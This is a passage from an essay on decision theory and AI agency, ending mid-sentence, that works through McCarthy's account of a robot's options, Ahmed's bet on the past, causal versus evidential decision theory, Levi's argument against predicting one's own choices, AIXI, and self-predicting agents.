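For the corridor robot, *p* is the control program, and the rest of the system is the motors, the wheels and the building. One sequence of signals would take the robot down the short corridor and another down the long one, so it can take either. It can do so at any blockage rate and for either value of the memory bit. The robot can't fly to the packing station, because no signals from the program would lift it off the floor. The definition doesn't depend on which signals the program will actually send, so it gives the same options whether or not the program is deterministic.

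McCarthy later applied the idea to free will. A robot can reason with a simplified theory in which several actions are possible, then compare their results and choose the best by a completely deterministic process. He regarded this as a useful ability that comes in degrees and that engineers would have to design into robots.

His definition suits decision models well. To fill in the row for the long corridor, someone has to work out what would happen if the robot went that way, and applying the definition requires the same step. A causal influence diagram leaves the decision node open so that users can work this out for each action. If the first premise uses "open to the agent" only in his sense, the third premise is false, because a program whose state and input allow only one action may still control motors that would respond to other signals.

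The definition can be too broad, though. Suppose a programmer forgot to include any instruction that sends the "turn left" signal. The motors would still respond to that signal, so by the definition the robot can turn left. List similarly objects to the view that people can do otherwise if they would succeed if they tried. Someone with a deep psychological obsession might be incapable of trying, yet still meet that condition. He also rejects the view that a general disposition is enough. A pianist may be disposed to play a Beethoven sonata flawlessly and still freeze at an audition, unable to do much to play better.

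One remedy is to count only signals that the program would send in some relevant circumstances. The corridor robot takes the long route when it believes the blockage rate is above 25%, so that route is an option for it even when it believes the rate is 20%, but not for the robot with the missing instruction. This is close to Christopher Taylor and Daniel Dennett's "broad" sense of possibility, which List summarises. On their view, an agent could have done otherwise if it does otherwise in situations slightly different from the actual one. List finds this somewhat ad hoc, and it is unclear how different the situations may be. A change in the blockage rate from 20% to 26% seems small enough, but a change to 80% would also send the robot down the long corridor. This matters less for a decision model, because the modeller can specify the range of circumstances the robot has to handle.

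The philosopher John Maier instead treats an agent's options as basic, rather than defining them in terms of some other kind of possibility. According to List, Maier has also argued that AI systems can have free will, because people can view them as agents that make choices and can apply decision theory to them. Taking options as basic fits decision theory, which normally begins with a list of options, but it gives little help to someone who doubts that a particular program has any options. In the early paper that List discusses, Maier took no explicit view on how an agent's options relate to what is physically possible.

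### Random sampling and predictability

Language models often give different answers to the same prompt, so they may seem to escape the objection. The model calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software then uses these probabilities to draw one at random. A setting called temperature controls how widely the draws vary. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most probable token, so the output is deterministic in principle, although small rounding differences can still change it in practice.

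The random numbers usually come from a formula that starts from a stored value called a seed. Anyone who knew the seed, the model and the prompt could work out the answer in advance. The seed therefore does the same job as the robot's memory bit, and the second premise of the objection is still true as long as "complete state" includes the seed.

A physical source of randomness could make that premise false, but it would not give the system any new options. Suppose a random device sends the corridor robot down the long corridor on 10% of trips when the blockage rate is 20%. The robot's average score falls from −14 to −14.1. It could already have taken the long corridor, in McCarthy's sense, and now it sometimes does so for no reason. List and Rabinowicz compare such random events to a photon that may pass through either of two slits. They argue that free action takes more than picking at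 random, because the agent also has to endorse what it does.

Removing the randomness doesn't take away options either. In *Moral Agency in Silico*, Porter (2024) set the temperature to zero to make language models deterministic, then gave them moral dilemmas and added details such as a personal relationship or social pressure. The models adjusted their judgements, which Porter interprets as responsiveness to reasons and hence as a form of free will in Dennett's sense. That interpretation is generous, since changing a prompt can have many other effects. But the experiment shows that a system can give different answers in different circumstances without random draws.

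This also weakens the part of Rehak's case that relies on determinism. He does not think that random parameters give ChatGPT agency, and he is probably right. But if adding randomness would not make a system an agent, determinism cannot be the main reason it is not one. His argument therefore depends on his other reasons, that AI systems lack internal representations and intentions of their own.

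Some writers on AI connect free will with unpredictability instead. List replies that he always orders a non-alcoholic drink in restaurants, and that friends who know his tastes can predict this, but he still chooses the drink. The corridor robot is just as predictable at a blockage rate of 5%, where the short corridor scores −11 and the long one −15. Whether an observer can predict a system depends on what the observer knows and how much they can calculate. If a deterministic program picks corridors using a secret seed, a warehouse worker may be unable to predict its choice, while the engineer who set the seed may predict it easily. The program has the same two corridors to choose from in either case.

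## Decision rules when the choice may be predetermined

Both corridors are options for the warehouse robot under McCarthy's definition, even if its program is deterministic. But a decision model must also give each option an expected utility, including the one the robot will reject. If the robot believes that the past has already settled its choice, it has to assign a value to an option that the past and the laws of nature rule out.

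### Ahmed's bet on the past

The philosopher Arif Ahmed turned this difficulty into a bet. An agent is certain that determinism is true and has to take one of two bets on the same claim. The claim is that the state of the universe at noon yesterday, together with the actual laws of nature, determined that the agent would take Bet 2. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, gives the stakes in dollars:

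| | The past determined Bet 2 | The past determined Bet 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Take Bet 1 | +10 | −1 |
| Take Bet 2 | +1 | −10 |

The past determined whichever bet the agent takes, so two of the four cells are impossible. The agent loses 1 if it takes Bet 1 and wins 1 if it takes Bet 2. Ahmed concludes that only Bet 2 is rational, and Kment agrees.

An agent that follows evidential decision theory takes Bet 2. Given that it takes Bet 1, the probability that the past determined that it would take Bet 2 is 0, so Bet 1 is worth 0 × 10 + 1 × (−1) = −1. Given that it takes Bet 2, that probability is 1, so Bet 2 is worth 1 × 1 + 0 × (−10) = 1.

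An agent that follows causal decision theory reasons that it cannot affect the past, so it uses the same probability in both rows. If it gives probability p to the past having determined Bet 2, then

EU(Bet 1) = 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1
EU(Bet 2) = p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10.

Bet 1 is ahead by 9 whatever p is. The agent takes it and loses 1, as it could have predicted.

The sum includes the unreachable 10 because of a counterfactual, a statement about what would happen if the agent did something it may not do. On David Lewis's account, the closest situation in which an agent acts differently has the same past until just before the choice, when a small violation of the actual laws of nature, which Lewis called a "miracle", changes the course of events. If the past determined that the agent would take Bet 2, the closest situation in which it takes Bet 1 still includes yesterday's actual state,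 so the agent wins 10 there.

Some philosophers keep the laws fixed and let the past differ slightly. A causal theorist who does this gets Ahmed's bet right, but Kment changes the bet so that this approach fails too. The new claim is that yesterday's *actual* state, together with whatever laws hold, determined Bet 2. Letting the past differ does not change what yesterday's actual state was, so the agent again takes Bet 1 and loses.

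Gallow argues in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* that all the theory's founders relied on counterfactuals or accepted a counterfactual version of it, so the problem isn't limited to one unusual version. Judging an action by what it causes, rather than by counterfactuals, leads to a different mistake. In another of Kment's examples, pressing a button today would cause the world to improve tomorrow, but Mary is certain to press a second button later with the same effect. An agent that wanted its action to cause good results would have to press the first button, even though the world will improve anyway and the agent doesn't care who causes the improvement.

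Newcomb's problem prevents causal theorists from simply switching to the evidential calculation. An agent can take an opaque box alone or take both it and a transparent box containing $1,000. Yesterday a predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the evidential values are $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both. Causal theorists still take both, because the contents of the opaque box are already fixed and taking both adds $1,000 either way. Ahmed's table has the same structure, with one row better in every column, so causal theorists need a rule that distinguishes the two cases.

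### Solomon's predetermination problem

A choice that may be predetermined can cause problems even when nobody is betting on the past. Suppose the corridor robot thinks that the past has determined its route, with a 60% chance that the route is the short corridor, and that the route is independent of blockages. The full table then has four states.

| | Short determined, clear | Short determined, blocked | Long determined, clear | Long determined, blocked |
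|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Take the short corridor | −10 | −30 | ? | ? |
| Take the long corridor | ? | ? | −15 | −15 |

The question marks stand for contradictions. The robot cannot take the short corridor if the past and the laws determined that it would take the long one, so there is no outcome to assign a utility to. Yet the robot cannot influence what the past determined, so on the causal approach it must keep the probabilities of 0.32 and 0.08 when it evaluates the short corridor. The expected utility of that corridor is −8.4 plus 0.4 times something undefined, so it is undefined too. It would be undefined even if there were only a 1% chance that the past determined the choice.

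Pruss (2010) argued in *Causal decision theory and determinism* that someone who is sure of determinism cannot consistently deliberate, because they try to estimate two values, one of which doesn't exist. In *Causal decision theory's predetermination problem*, Toby Solomon describes three ways to avoid the problem and argues that each has a serious drawback.

An agent could assume, whatever the evidence, that its choice is not predetermined. It would then leave out every state that contains a question mark. Kment illustrates the problem with an agent who is almost certain that determinism is true. Betting on determinism wins $1,000,000 if it is true and nothing if it is false. Betting against it loses $1,000,000 if it is true and wins $1 if it is false. An agent that ignored the possibility of determinism would bet against it to win $1.

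Alternatively, the agent could give impossible combinations a probability of zero. The remaining probabilities then depend on which option it is considering, even though it cannot influence the past. The argument for always taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem assumes those probabilities are the same for both options. If the agent is certain that the past and the laws guaranteed a correct prediction, the only combinations left are one box with $1,000,000 and both boxes with $1,000, so it takes one box.

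The last option is to fill in the question marks with what would happen if a small miracle allowed the other choice. This works well for the robot. The short corridor would still take 10 or 30 minutes, so its expected utility returns to −14, and the long corridor's to −15. But the same method puts the unreachable 10 back into Ahmed's bet.

### Elga's two bets and Fusco's answer

Adam Elga's *Confession of a causal decision theorist* extends the problem beyond particular formulas. In the first of its two bets, adapted from Ahmed, an agent is very confident that D, a deterministic system of laws, is true. The agent can raise its hand to endorse D or keep it down to deny D, and it wants only to be right. Elga thinks it should raise its hand.

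The second bet is a Newcomb problem with the same two actions. H describes the distant past and covers every starting state from which, according to D, the agent would raise its hand. If H is true, the agent receives a large prize, say $1,000,000, whatever it does. Keeping its hand down earns an extra $1,000. The agent cannot change the distant past, so a causal theorist should say that it ought to keep its hand down.

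Elga proves that a way of supposing an action cannot give both answers if it assigns zero probability to the combinations D rules out and some probability to the rest. Suppose D keeps a probability of 99% whichever action the agent imagines. If the agent imagines raising its hand, D can be true only if H is true, so H has a probability of at least 99%. If it imagines keeping its hand down, D can be true only if H is false, so H has a probability of at most 1%. In the second bet, raising the hand is then worth at least $990,000, and keeping it down is worth at most $10,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. The agent therefore raises its hand, which amounts to taking one box.

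The exact percentage doesn't matter. The agent will raise its hand in the first bet only if it finds D more probable, supposing it raises its hand, than not-D, supposing it doesn't. H is then more probable supposing the agent raises its hand than supposing it doesn't, so a big enough prize for H will outweigh any fixed payment for keeping the hand down.

The proof requires the agent to evaluate both bets with the same probabilities. Fusco, in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, replies that an agent's probabilities can change during deliberation in response to the prizes on offer. In her main example, someone in Hoboken, New Jersey, can stay or take a free bus to Secaucus, and begins 75% confident of staying. A very reliable predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if she predicted staying, or $15 in Secaucus if she predicted going. At the starting probabilities, staying is worth $7.50 and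 going is worth $3.75. On Brian Skyrms's theory of deliberation, the person therefore becomes more confident of staying, and so more confident that the money is in Hoboken, until they are certain of both.

Suppose instead that a second predictor has put $20 in the person's bank account if she predicted that they would stay, and has left $5 in Secaucus that they can collect if they go. Going is worth $5 more whatever she predicted, so the person becomes certain that they will go and that the predictor foresaw it. They started with the same probabilities in both cases but ended with different ones. Fusco argues that an agent can likewise raise its hand in Elga's first bet and keep it down in the second.

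Someone might insist that the agent face both of Elga's bets at once, so that it cannot have two sets of final probabilities. Fusco answers that the prizes then add up and the combined choice need not be a Newcomb problem. If being right about D pays $2,000 and keeping the hand down pays $1,000, a causal theorist may raise the hand, but if being right pays only $100, they should keep it down.

Fusco's answer means that an agent's beliefs about what the past determined can depend on how much it will be paid. She calls this a "modest exception" to the view that beliefs should be independent of values. Her answer deals with Elga's proof, but changing probabilities cannot by itself fix the standard formula's result in Ahmed's original bet, where Bet 1 comes out 9 higher at every value of p.

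### Changing the formula

Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, keep counterfactuals but exclude some of them. In their example, Simone is 99% confident of a claim about the past. If she bets on it, she wins a car worth $10,000 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. She also knows that if the claim is true, the past and the laws of nature determine that she will not bet. The standard causal calculation values the bet at almost $9,900, although the only possible result of betting is losing $10. Sandgren and Williamson accept that she would win the car if the claim were true and she bet. But winning that way would require a violation of the laws of nature, so they think it is wishful to count it as a reason to bet.

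Their theory, Selective Causal Decision Theory, first identifies each hypothesis K on which option A would involve a violation of the laws. It then spreads A's probability over the other hypotheses:

U(A) = Σₖ P(K | no excluded hypothesis is true) · u(A, K).

The agent may exclude different hypotheses for different options. For Bet 1 it excludes the past that determined Bet 2, which leaves a payoff of −1, and for Bet 2 it excludes the past that determined Bet 1, which leaves a payoff of 1. In an ordinary Newcomb problem, the agent may believe that one outcome would break the laws, but it doesn't know which, so it excludes nothing and takes both boxes.

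Solomon (2022), in *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, accepts that this rule avoids Ahmed's counterexamples but doubts that it always leads to taking both boxes. The formula gives some reason for this doubt. If an agent is certain that the laws guarantee a correct prediction, taking one box and finding it empty would break the laws, as would taking both and finding the million. The remaining outcomes are $1,000,000 for taking one box and $1,000 for taking both.

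Sandgren and Williamson also leave open how sure an agent must be that an outcome would break the laws of nature before excluding it. They consider requiring complete certainty, high confidence or knowledge. If Ahmed's agent is only 99% confident that the past determined its choice, it takes Bet 1 if certainty is required and Bet 2 if high confidence is enough.

Kment objects with an example in which an agent must choose between two bets. A coin with a 60% chance of landing tails was tossed yesterday, out of the agent's sight. Bet 1 pays $1 if the past determined that the agent would take Bet 2 *or* the coin landed heads. Bet 2 pays $1 if the past determined that the agent would take Bet 2 *and* the coin landed tails. An agent that takes Bet 1 wins only if the coin landed heads (a 40% chance), and one that takes Bet 2 wins if it landed tails (60%). Yet the laws allow the agent to win or lose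 either bet, so on Kment's reading Sandgren and Williamson's rule excludes nothing. If p is the agent's probability that the past determined Bet 2, the agent values Bet 1 at 0.4 + 0.6p and Bet 2 at 0.6p, so it takes Bet 1.

Kment proposes a different condition. The agent should evaluate each option on the assumption that everything its decision doesn't affect, including the past and the laws, allows it to take that option:

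U(A) = Σₖ P(K | the unaffected facts allow A) · u(A, K).

Here K is a complete description of the facts that the choice does not affect. If those facts allow Bet 1 and determinism is true, the past determined Bet 1, so Bet 1 is worth −1 in Ahmed's case and 0.4 in the coin case. By the same reasoning, Bet 2 is worth 1 in the first case and 0.6 in the second.

The table compares the four rules for an agent that is certain the past determined its choice. The predictor in the Newcomb problem is right 99% of the time, and the laws do not guarantee a correct prediction.

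| Rule | Ahmed's bet | Coin bet | Newcomb's problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal decision theory | Bet 1 | Bet 1 | Both boxes |
| Evidential decision theory | Bet 2 | Bet 2 | One box |
| Sandgren and Williamson | Bet 2 | Bet 1 | Both boxes |
| Kment | Bet 2 | Bet 2 | One box |

Kment's rule matches evidential decision theory in every column, and he proves that the two always agree for an agent that is certain its choice is determined. His rule matches causal decision theory for an agent that is certain its choice is not determined, and an agent that is unsure takes a weighted average of the two. Most causal theorists will consider one-boxing a mistake, but Kment thinks the argument for taking both boxes fails in this case because the same argument would support Bet 1 in Ahmed's case.

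The switch between the two theories can be abrupt. Suppose an agent thinks the opaque box is equally likely to be full or empty, and is certain that the past gave one of its options a probability of 99.99% without determining it. By Kment's rule, taking one box is worth $500,000 and taking both is worth $501,000. If the agent becomes certain that the past determined its choice, the values change to $990,000 and $11,000. A robot that knew its program was deterministic would take one box, while a robot with a physical random device that overrode the program once in 10,000 choices would take both.

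Kment replies that the jump is less surprising once we see its source. If the past determined the agent's choice, then assuming that the past allowed taking one box means assuming that the agent takes one box, which is strong evidence that the box is full. If the past left both options possible, the assumption gives the agent no information. This explains the jump, but it will persuade only someone who already accepts that an agent should evaluate each option on the assumption that the past allowed it.

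McNamara (2024), in *Causal decision theory, context, and determinism*, argues that the classic theory pays too little attention to how the meaning of counterfactuals such as "if I took Bet 1" varies with context. His version keeps the principle that an agent should aim for good expected consequences, but changes which situations the counterfactuals refer to. He argues that this avoids the problems that determinism causes for the classic theory. A contextual theory could also answer Elga if the two bets had different contexts, since the proof requires the same way of supposing an action for both. But an artificial agent using such a theory would need an explicit rule for settling the context, and the choice of rule would determine what it did in cases like these.

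Another of Ahmed's examples tests decision rules with a bet on the laws of nature themselves. An agent is confident that a deterministic principle is a law, and it must either assert or deny the principle. Ahmed holds that the agent should assert the principle, because it wants to say something true. The standard causal formula never ranks asserting above denying, since doing anything other than what the principle determined would make the principle false. Kment says that Sandgren and Williamson acknowledge that their first rule fails here too. They have since suggested two remedies. One uses impossible situations in which both the past and the laws stay as they are, and the other treats the example as not a genuine decision.

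### Whether a predetermined choice is a decision at all

Another response, from James Joyce, is that if only one of the bets in Ahmed's case is compatible with the past and the laws of nature, the agent has no decision to make, so causal decision theory cannot give a wrong answer. If this is right, the case shows a limit on what counts as a choice, and perhaps on which systems are agents.

In 1988, Jordan Howard Sobel made the related argument that an agent facing a predictor that cannot be wrong cannot consistently think of both actions as open. Sandgren and Williamson think the argument also covers deterministic cases. They reply that it would then apply to every choice an agent made if determinism were true, including choices that involve no bet on the past. Sobel's argument assumes that an option is open only if the complete past and the laws of nature allow it, which List and other compatibilists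 deny.

In Joyce's more careful version, whether an agent faces a decision depends on how it describes the states. Someone choosing whether to take an umbrella can use the states "rain" and "no rain", which leave both options open even if determinism is true. But the payoffs of Ahmed's bet depend on what the past determined, so the agent has to include that in its states. On this view, the robot faces a real decision when its table lists only whether the corridor is clear, and the question marks appear only because someone added unnecessary detail.

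Sandgren and Williamson doubt that a choice stops being a choice because the person making it cares about what the past determined. They describe two people, Barbara and Ian, who each choose between X and Y. There are three hypotheses about the past. On the first, the past determines that the person takes X and loses 100. On the second, it determines that they take X and win 200, and on the third, that they take Y and win 100. Barbara is almost certain of the first hypothesis and Ian of the second. It seems sensible to advise Barbara to take Y and Ian to take X, but if neither faces a decision, there is no advice to give.

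They also describe a choice among three options in which each possible past rules out only one. Every past leaves two options open, so even Sobel and Joyce should agree that the agent has a decision to make. Suppose the first option pays 100 on the past that rules it out and nothing otherwise, while each of the others pays 10 on every past that allows it. An agent following the standard causal formula would take the first option if it were confident enough that the past ruled that option out, and it would get nothing. The formula therefore goes wrong even when the past has not settled what the agent will do.

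That makes it hard to blame the errors on a lack of agency. An engineer could build two deterministic robots with the same options, the same beliefs about the past and the same desire for money, but give one the causal rule and the other the evidential rule. If offered Ahmed's bet, the first would lose a dollar and the second would win one. Determinism cannot explain this difference because both robots are deterministic. The difference comes from how each robot values the bet it does not take. To conclude that neither robot is an agent, a critic would need an argument separate from Ahmed's bet to show that a system with only one possible future has no real options.

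## Whether an agent can include its own choice in its model

When the corridor robot gives a 60% chance that the past determined it would take the short corridor, it also gives a 60% chance to taking that corridor. Assigning probabilities to one's own choices is self-prediction, and other parts of decision theory rely on it too. Jeffrey's evidential formula divides by the probability of the option, and in Fusco's answer to Elga, agents become more confident of one option as they deliberate. The probability of a choice is harder to make sense of than the probability of a blockage, because the agent is about to make that choice.

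### The case against predicting one's own choice

In 1977, the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn wrote that almost anyone would find it absurd to suppose that people have probabilities for things under their own control. Isaac Levi later defended a similar view under the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction". On this view, an agent may predict other people's actions, or its own actions next week, but not the act it is now deliberating about.

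In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi (2007) holds that a deliberating agent must regard each of its options as a serious possibility, meaning that nothing the agent is certain of rules the option out. He also holds that the agent should not assign a probability to taking any of its options. He objects that such probabilities are useless in deliberation and that using them like other probabilities has an unacceptable result, though he doesn't claim that they are contradictory in themselves.

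The argument uses a common measure of belief, the most an agent would pay for a bet. If the robot would pay up to 7 for a bet that returns 10 when the short corridor is clear, its probability for "clear" is 70%. This works because the bet does not affect whether the corridor is clear. Now suppose someone offers the robot a bet that costs 3 and returns 10 if it takes the *long* corridor, both in units of utility.

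| | Refuse the bet | Accept the bet |
|---|---|---|
| Take the short corridor | −14 | −14 − 3 = −17 |
| Take the long corridor | −15 | −15 − 3 + 10 = −8 |

The robot does best by accepting the bet and taking the long corridor, and the bet acts only as a reward for taking that corridor. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, set out a similar table and point out that it does not include the agent's probability of performing the act.

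The price the robot would pay therefore doesn't show what it expected to do. It would pay up to 9 for this bet, which would normally indicate 90% confidence, but without the bet it would take the short corridor. The apparent confidence also changes with the size of the prize. The robot would pay up to 99 for a bet that returned 100, which would suggest 99% confidence, and up to 1 for a bet that returned 2, which would suggest 50%.

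Levi uses such bets to argue that an agent should not have these probabilities at all. Applied to the robot, his argument goes as follows:

1. If an agent uses a probability to guide its choices, that probability must match the odds at which it would bet.
2. A robot that prefers the short corridor would pay up to the full prize for a bet that it will take the short corridor, because it can make sure of winning.
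3. Its probability of taking the short corridor is therefore 100%, and it is certain that it will not take the long one.
4. A deliberating agent must regard each of its options as a serious possibility, so the long corridor is not one of the robot's options.
5. The same reasoning applies to every choice, so the rule of choice never rules out an option that the agent has.

A rule of choice that never ruled out any option would be pointless. Levi avoids this result by denying that a deliberating agent should assign probabilities to its own choices.

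### Where the critics disagree

In a passage from 2002 that Liu and Price quote, Wlodek Rabinowicz accepts that betting odds are an unreliable measure of an agent's probability for an event when the offer of a bet would influence that event. He concludes only that the link between probabilities and betting odds is looser than it first seems. On this view, the agent can still have a probability for the event even when the odds don't measure it correctly.

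Rabinowicz also objects that an agent may be willing to bet on an act while performing it, but not to take the bet by itself. Levi replies that a deliberating agent never faces the bet by itself, since it can always combine the bet with whichever act it likes. If the agent can't choose the act, it is free to predict it, but then it isn't deliberating about it. This reply supports the claim that bets cannot measure the probability of an act during deliberation. But it doesn't show that the agent has no such probability, unless having a probability is the same as being disposed to bet in a certain way.

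Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, disputes the later steps. An agent need not be certain that it will choose rationally, because its evidence may leave some doubt. Even if it is certain, it may not yet know which option is rational, and the purpose of deliberating is to find out. The corridor robot could store the information that it always takes the higher-scoring option and still not have calculated the scores. If someone replies that an ideally rational agent would see the answer at once, Hájek says that such an agent has no need to deliberate.

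He also distinguishes being certain that one will not do something from being unable to do it. A diner who is certain to order red wine can still order white. This fits McCarthy's definition of what a robot can do, since the motors would respond to the signals for the long corridor even if the robot were certain it would not send them. If an agent's options are the things it can do in this sense, the fourth step of the argument fails.

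A ban on these probabilities would also cover events that depend on the choice. Hájek imagines a man who is choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and whose wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he may not assign a probability to going to Iraq, he may not assign one to his wife's worrying either. Similarly, the robot could not assign a probability to the crate arriving after exactly 15 minutes, which happens only if the robot takes the long corridor. Hájek also finds it odd that onlookers may predict a choice when the person making it may not, since that person usually has more evidence, including a sense of which way they are leaning.

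James Joyce, another critic, rejects the assumption that a belief about one's own act would have to work like a belief about a blockage. According to Liu and Price, he treats what others call intentions as a kind of belief. But he also thinks a deliberating agent is entitled to ignore any evidence about what it is likely to do. On his view, even if the robot's log records that it took the short corridor on 90% of past trips, the robot does not need to consider that when it compares the corridors. Levi's supporters could accept most of this, which is one reason Liu and Price consider Joyce's disagreement with Levi largely about words.

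### What "credence" and "agent" mean

Liu and Price trace much of the dispute to the word "credence", the usual philosophical term for an agent's degree of belief. Frank Ramsey, who developed the betting approach in the 1920s, defined a credence as a disposition to choose some gambles over others. No such disposition can measure belief about the choice the agent is currently making, so on this definition Levi is right. On a broader definition, the missing credences are easy to supply. Liu and Price imagine a person whose phone assistant estimates what that person will do next. If the assistant's estimates count whenever the person has none, the combined system has credences about its present acts. Whether that system is a single agent also depends on how "agent" is defined.

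An engineer could build the same arrangement into the robot, with one component that reads the log and stores "short corridor: 90%" and another that calculates the scores. Both sides could agree about how this machine works and still disagree about whether the 90% is the robot's credence.

Liu and Price's *Heart of DARCness* (2019) answers the complaint that an agent's probabilities would have to vanish when deliberation starts and reappear when it ends. The paper argues that such gaps are normal in any system that takes time to update its beliefs. In its example, a detective named Marple was 75% confident before lunch that the butler was guilty, but she has since found new evidence and is still thinking about it. Reporting that she is 75% confident would be misleading, and there is no new figure to report yet.

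Liu and Price also explain why people might have less to say about their own present choices than onlookers do. Someone asked whether they believe it is raining normally checks the weather rather than examining their own mind. Similarly, someone asked which wine they will order looks at the menu and considers the wines. The comparison with Marple is less exact, because the diner's thinking determines what they order, whereas the butler's guilt was settled before Marple started thinking. Liu and Price acknowledge that the comparison does not by itself explain what is distinctive about deliberation.

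Even if the dispute is partly verbal, designers must still decide which numbers an agent's calculation should use. Ramsey noted that a person can have a degree of belief in one proposition given a second without having any definite belief in the second. A robot that follows evidential decision theory could therefore store the 20% chance of a blockage *given* that it takes the short corridor, without storing a probability that it will take that corridor. Fusco's answer to Elga is harder to defend this way because it needs the probabilities of the acts themselves.

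### Predictions that an agent can defeat

Showing an agent a prediction of its own action raises a separate problem. Suppose a program at the junction reads a display predicting whether it will take the short or the long corridor, and then takes the other one. Either prediction would be false once displayed, so no predictor can show the program a correct one, however much it knows about the program.

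This is a diagonal argument, the type of proof Alan Turing used in 1936 to show that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. The argument also limits what an agent can contain. If the contrary program included a subroutine that predicted its next act, the program would read the prediction and do the opposite, so the subroutine would have to be wrong or fail to finish in time.

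The argument rules out only a correct, definite prediction that reaches a contrary agent before it acts. An outsider who keeps the prediction from the agent can still predict it perfectly. For example, an engineer who knows that the display will read "short" can write "long" in a private notebook and be right every time. The contrary program can be deterministic, so its inability to predict its own act is not evidence that the act is undetermined.

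Most agents are not contrary. At a blockage rate of 20%, the ordinary corridor robot would ignore the display and take the short corridor, so "short" would be a correct prediction. A robot that always did what the display predicted would make either prediction correct.

An agent that maximises expected utility will be contrary if it has a reason to be. Suppose the display shows a probability *q* that the robot will take the short corridor, and the robot earns a bonus for being hard to predict. The bonus is 5 times the probability that the display gave to the corridor it does not take:

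EU(short) = −14 + 5(1 − q)
EU(long) = −15 + 5q.

| Displayed chance of the short corridor | EU(short) | EU(long) | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −9 | −15 | Takes the short corridor |
| 50% | −11.5 | −12.5 | Takes the short corridor |
| 60% | −12 | −12 | Is indifferent |
| 100% | −14 | −10 | Takes the long corridor |

Neither definite prediction is correct. The only probability that can be correct is 60%, and only if the robot breaks the tie at random, taking the short corridor 60% of the time. The prediction is then a fixed point, meaning that showing it produces the behaviour it predicts. If the robot always broke ties in favour of the short corridor, it would take that corridor every time the display showed 60%, and no displayed probability would be correct. An agent can therefore model its own choice accurately even when it has a reason to defy predictions, provided it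 can act at random when its options tie.

### AIXI, an agent outside its own model

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is an idealised agent that learns to act in an unknown environment. At each step it takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. It considers every environment whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, which includes every computable environment. Each environment ν starts with a weight of 2^−K(ν), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe starts with 1,024 times the weight of one that takes 20.

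As percepts arrive, AIXI uses Bayes' rule to shift weight towards the environments that predicted them best. Its probability for the next percept *e*, after history *h* and action *a*, is

ξ(e | h, a) = Σ_ν w(ν | h) · ν(e | h, a).

Here w(ν | h) is the current weight of an environment. AIXI then picks the action with the highest expected total reward, assuming it will also choose the best actions later.

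The action is an input to this formula, and AIXI never assigns it a probability or treats it as something to explain. This is consistent with Levi's ban on self-prediction. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a "Cartesian dualist", after Descartes' view that the mind is separate from the physical world. In AIXI's model, nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy. An AIXI robot could learn that rewards stop after a collision with a forklift, but it could not represent the collision as damaging the program that chooses its actions.

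AIXI also could not be part of any environment it considers, because its calculations cover infinitely many programs and its choices are harder to compute than any of those environments. It therefore doesn't consider any environment that contains a second AIXI. If it met one, it would have no correct hypothesis about the other agent, and its predictions would not be guaranteed to improve with experience.

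### Joint AIXI

The most direct way to put AIXI inside its own model is to have it predict its actions the same way it predicts its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter study such an agent, which they call joint AIXI. Each of its hypotheses predicts the whole sequence of actions and percepts, and the agent chooses the actions that are best under the resulting predictions.

When joint AIXI considers an action, it gives more weight to hypotheses that assigned that action a high probability, so it treats the action as evidence about the world. Wyeth and Hutter describe this as a kind of evidential decision theory, applied one action after another.

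Researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that such an agent would fail. Wyeth and Hutter show that it can fail in a very simple environment, in which the agent chooses 0 or 1 and the next percept repeats its choice. For at least one infinite sequence of actions, joint AIXI never becomes reliably certain that the percept will match, and the total probability it gives to the percepts falls towards zero. The ordinary AIXI mixture learns this environment whatever actions the agent takes.

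However, no program can generate the sequence that causes the failure, and the proof treats the actions as if an adversary had picked them. In practice, joint AIXI's own policy would pick them, and it might never produce such a sequence. Wyeth and Hutter therefore say they do not know whether the agent would learn to behave well in reasonable environments.

Joint AIXI's probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1, because some programs in its mixture stop producing output. Wyeth and Hutter also prove that if the agent rescales these probabilities to add up to 1, it eventually predicts the percepts of any deterministic environment in its class with near certainty, even when an adversary picks the actions. Whether this extends to environments that involve chance is an open problem, though they think it is unlikely.

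These difficulties arise because joint AIXI is still not one of its own hypotheses. It tries to predict its own actions, but its policy is harder to compute than any policy it considers.

### Agents that predict themselves and their copies

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops a theory of agents that include themselves in their hypotheses. Each hypothesis is a "universe" that specifies both how the agent behaves and how its surroundings respond. The agent starts with a weight for each universe and updates the weights twice per step, after its own action and again after the percept that follows.

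An agent can predict its own actions and still behave like an ordinary agent. An earlier design called Self-AIXI predicts its own policy but keeps those beliefs separate from its beliefs about the environment, so it doesn't treat its actions as evidence about the environment. Meulemans and colleagues prove that an agent with beliefs about universes will act just like an ordinary one if its starting beliefs about itself and its environment are independent. The difference comes from what they call functional similarity, where knowing the agent's policy gives information about its environment. This can happen when companies run many copies of one AI model, or when different agents arrive at the same solution to a problem.

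The main illustration is a one-round prisoner's dilemma between an agent and an exact copy of it. If both cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. An ordinary agent defects because it gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other player does. An agent that recognises its copy expects 2 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects, so it cooperates.

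The copy need not be certain. Suppose an agent thinks there is an 80% chance that the other player is a copy and will do the same as it does, and a 20% chance that it is an unrelated program that cooperates half the time. Suppose also that the agent starts with no idea which option it will take itself. The values of its options are then

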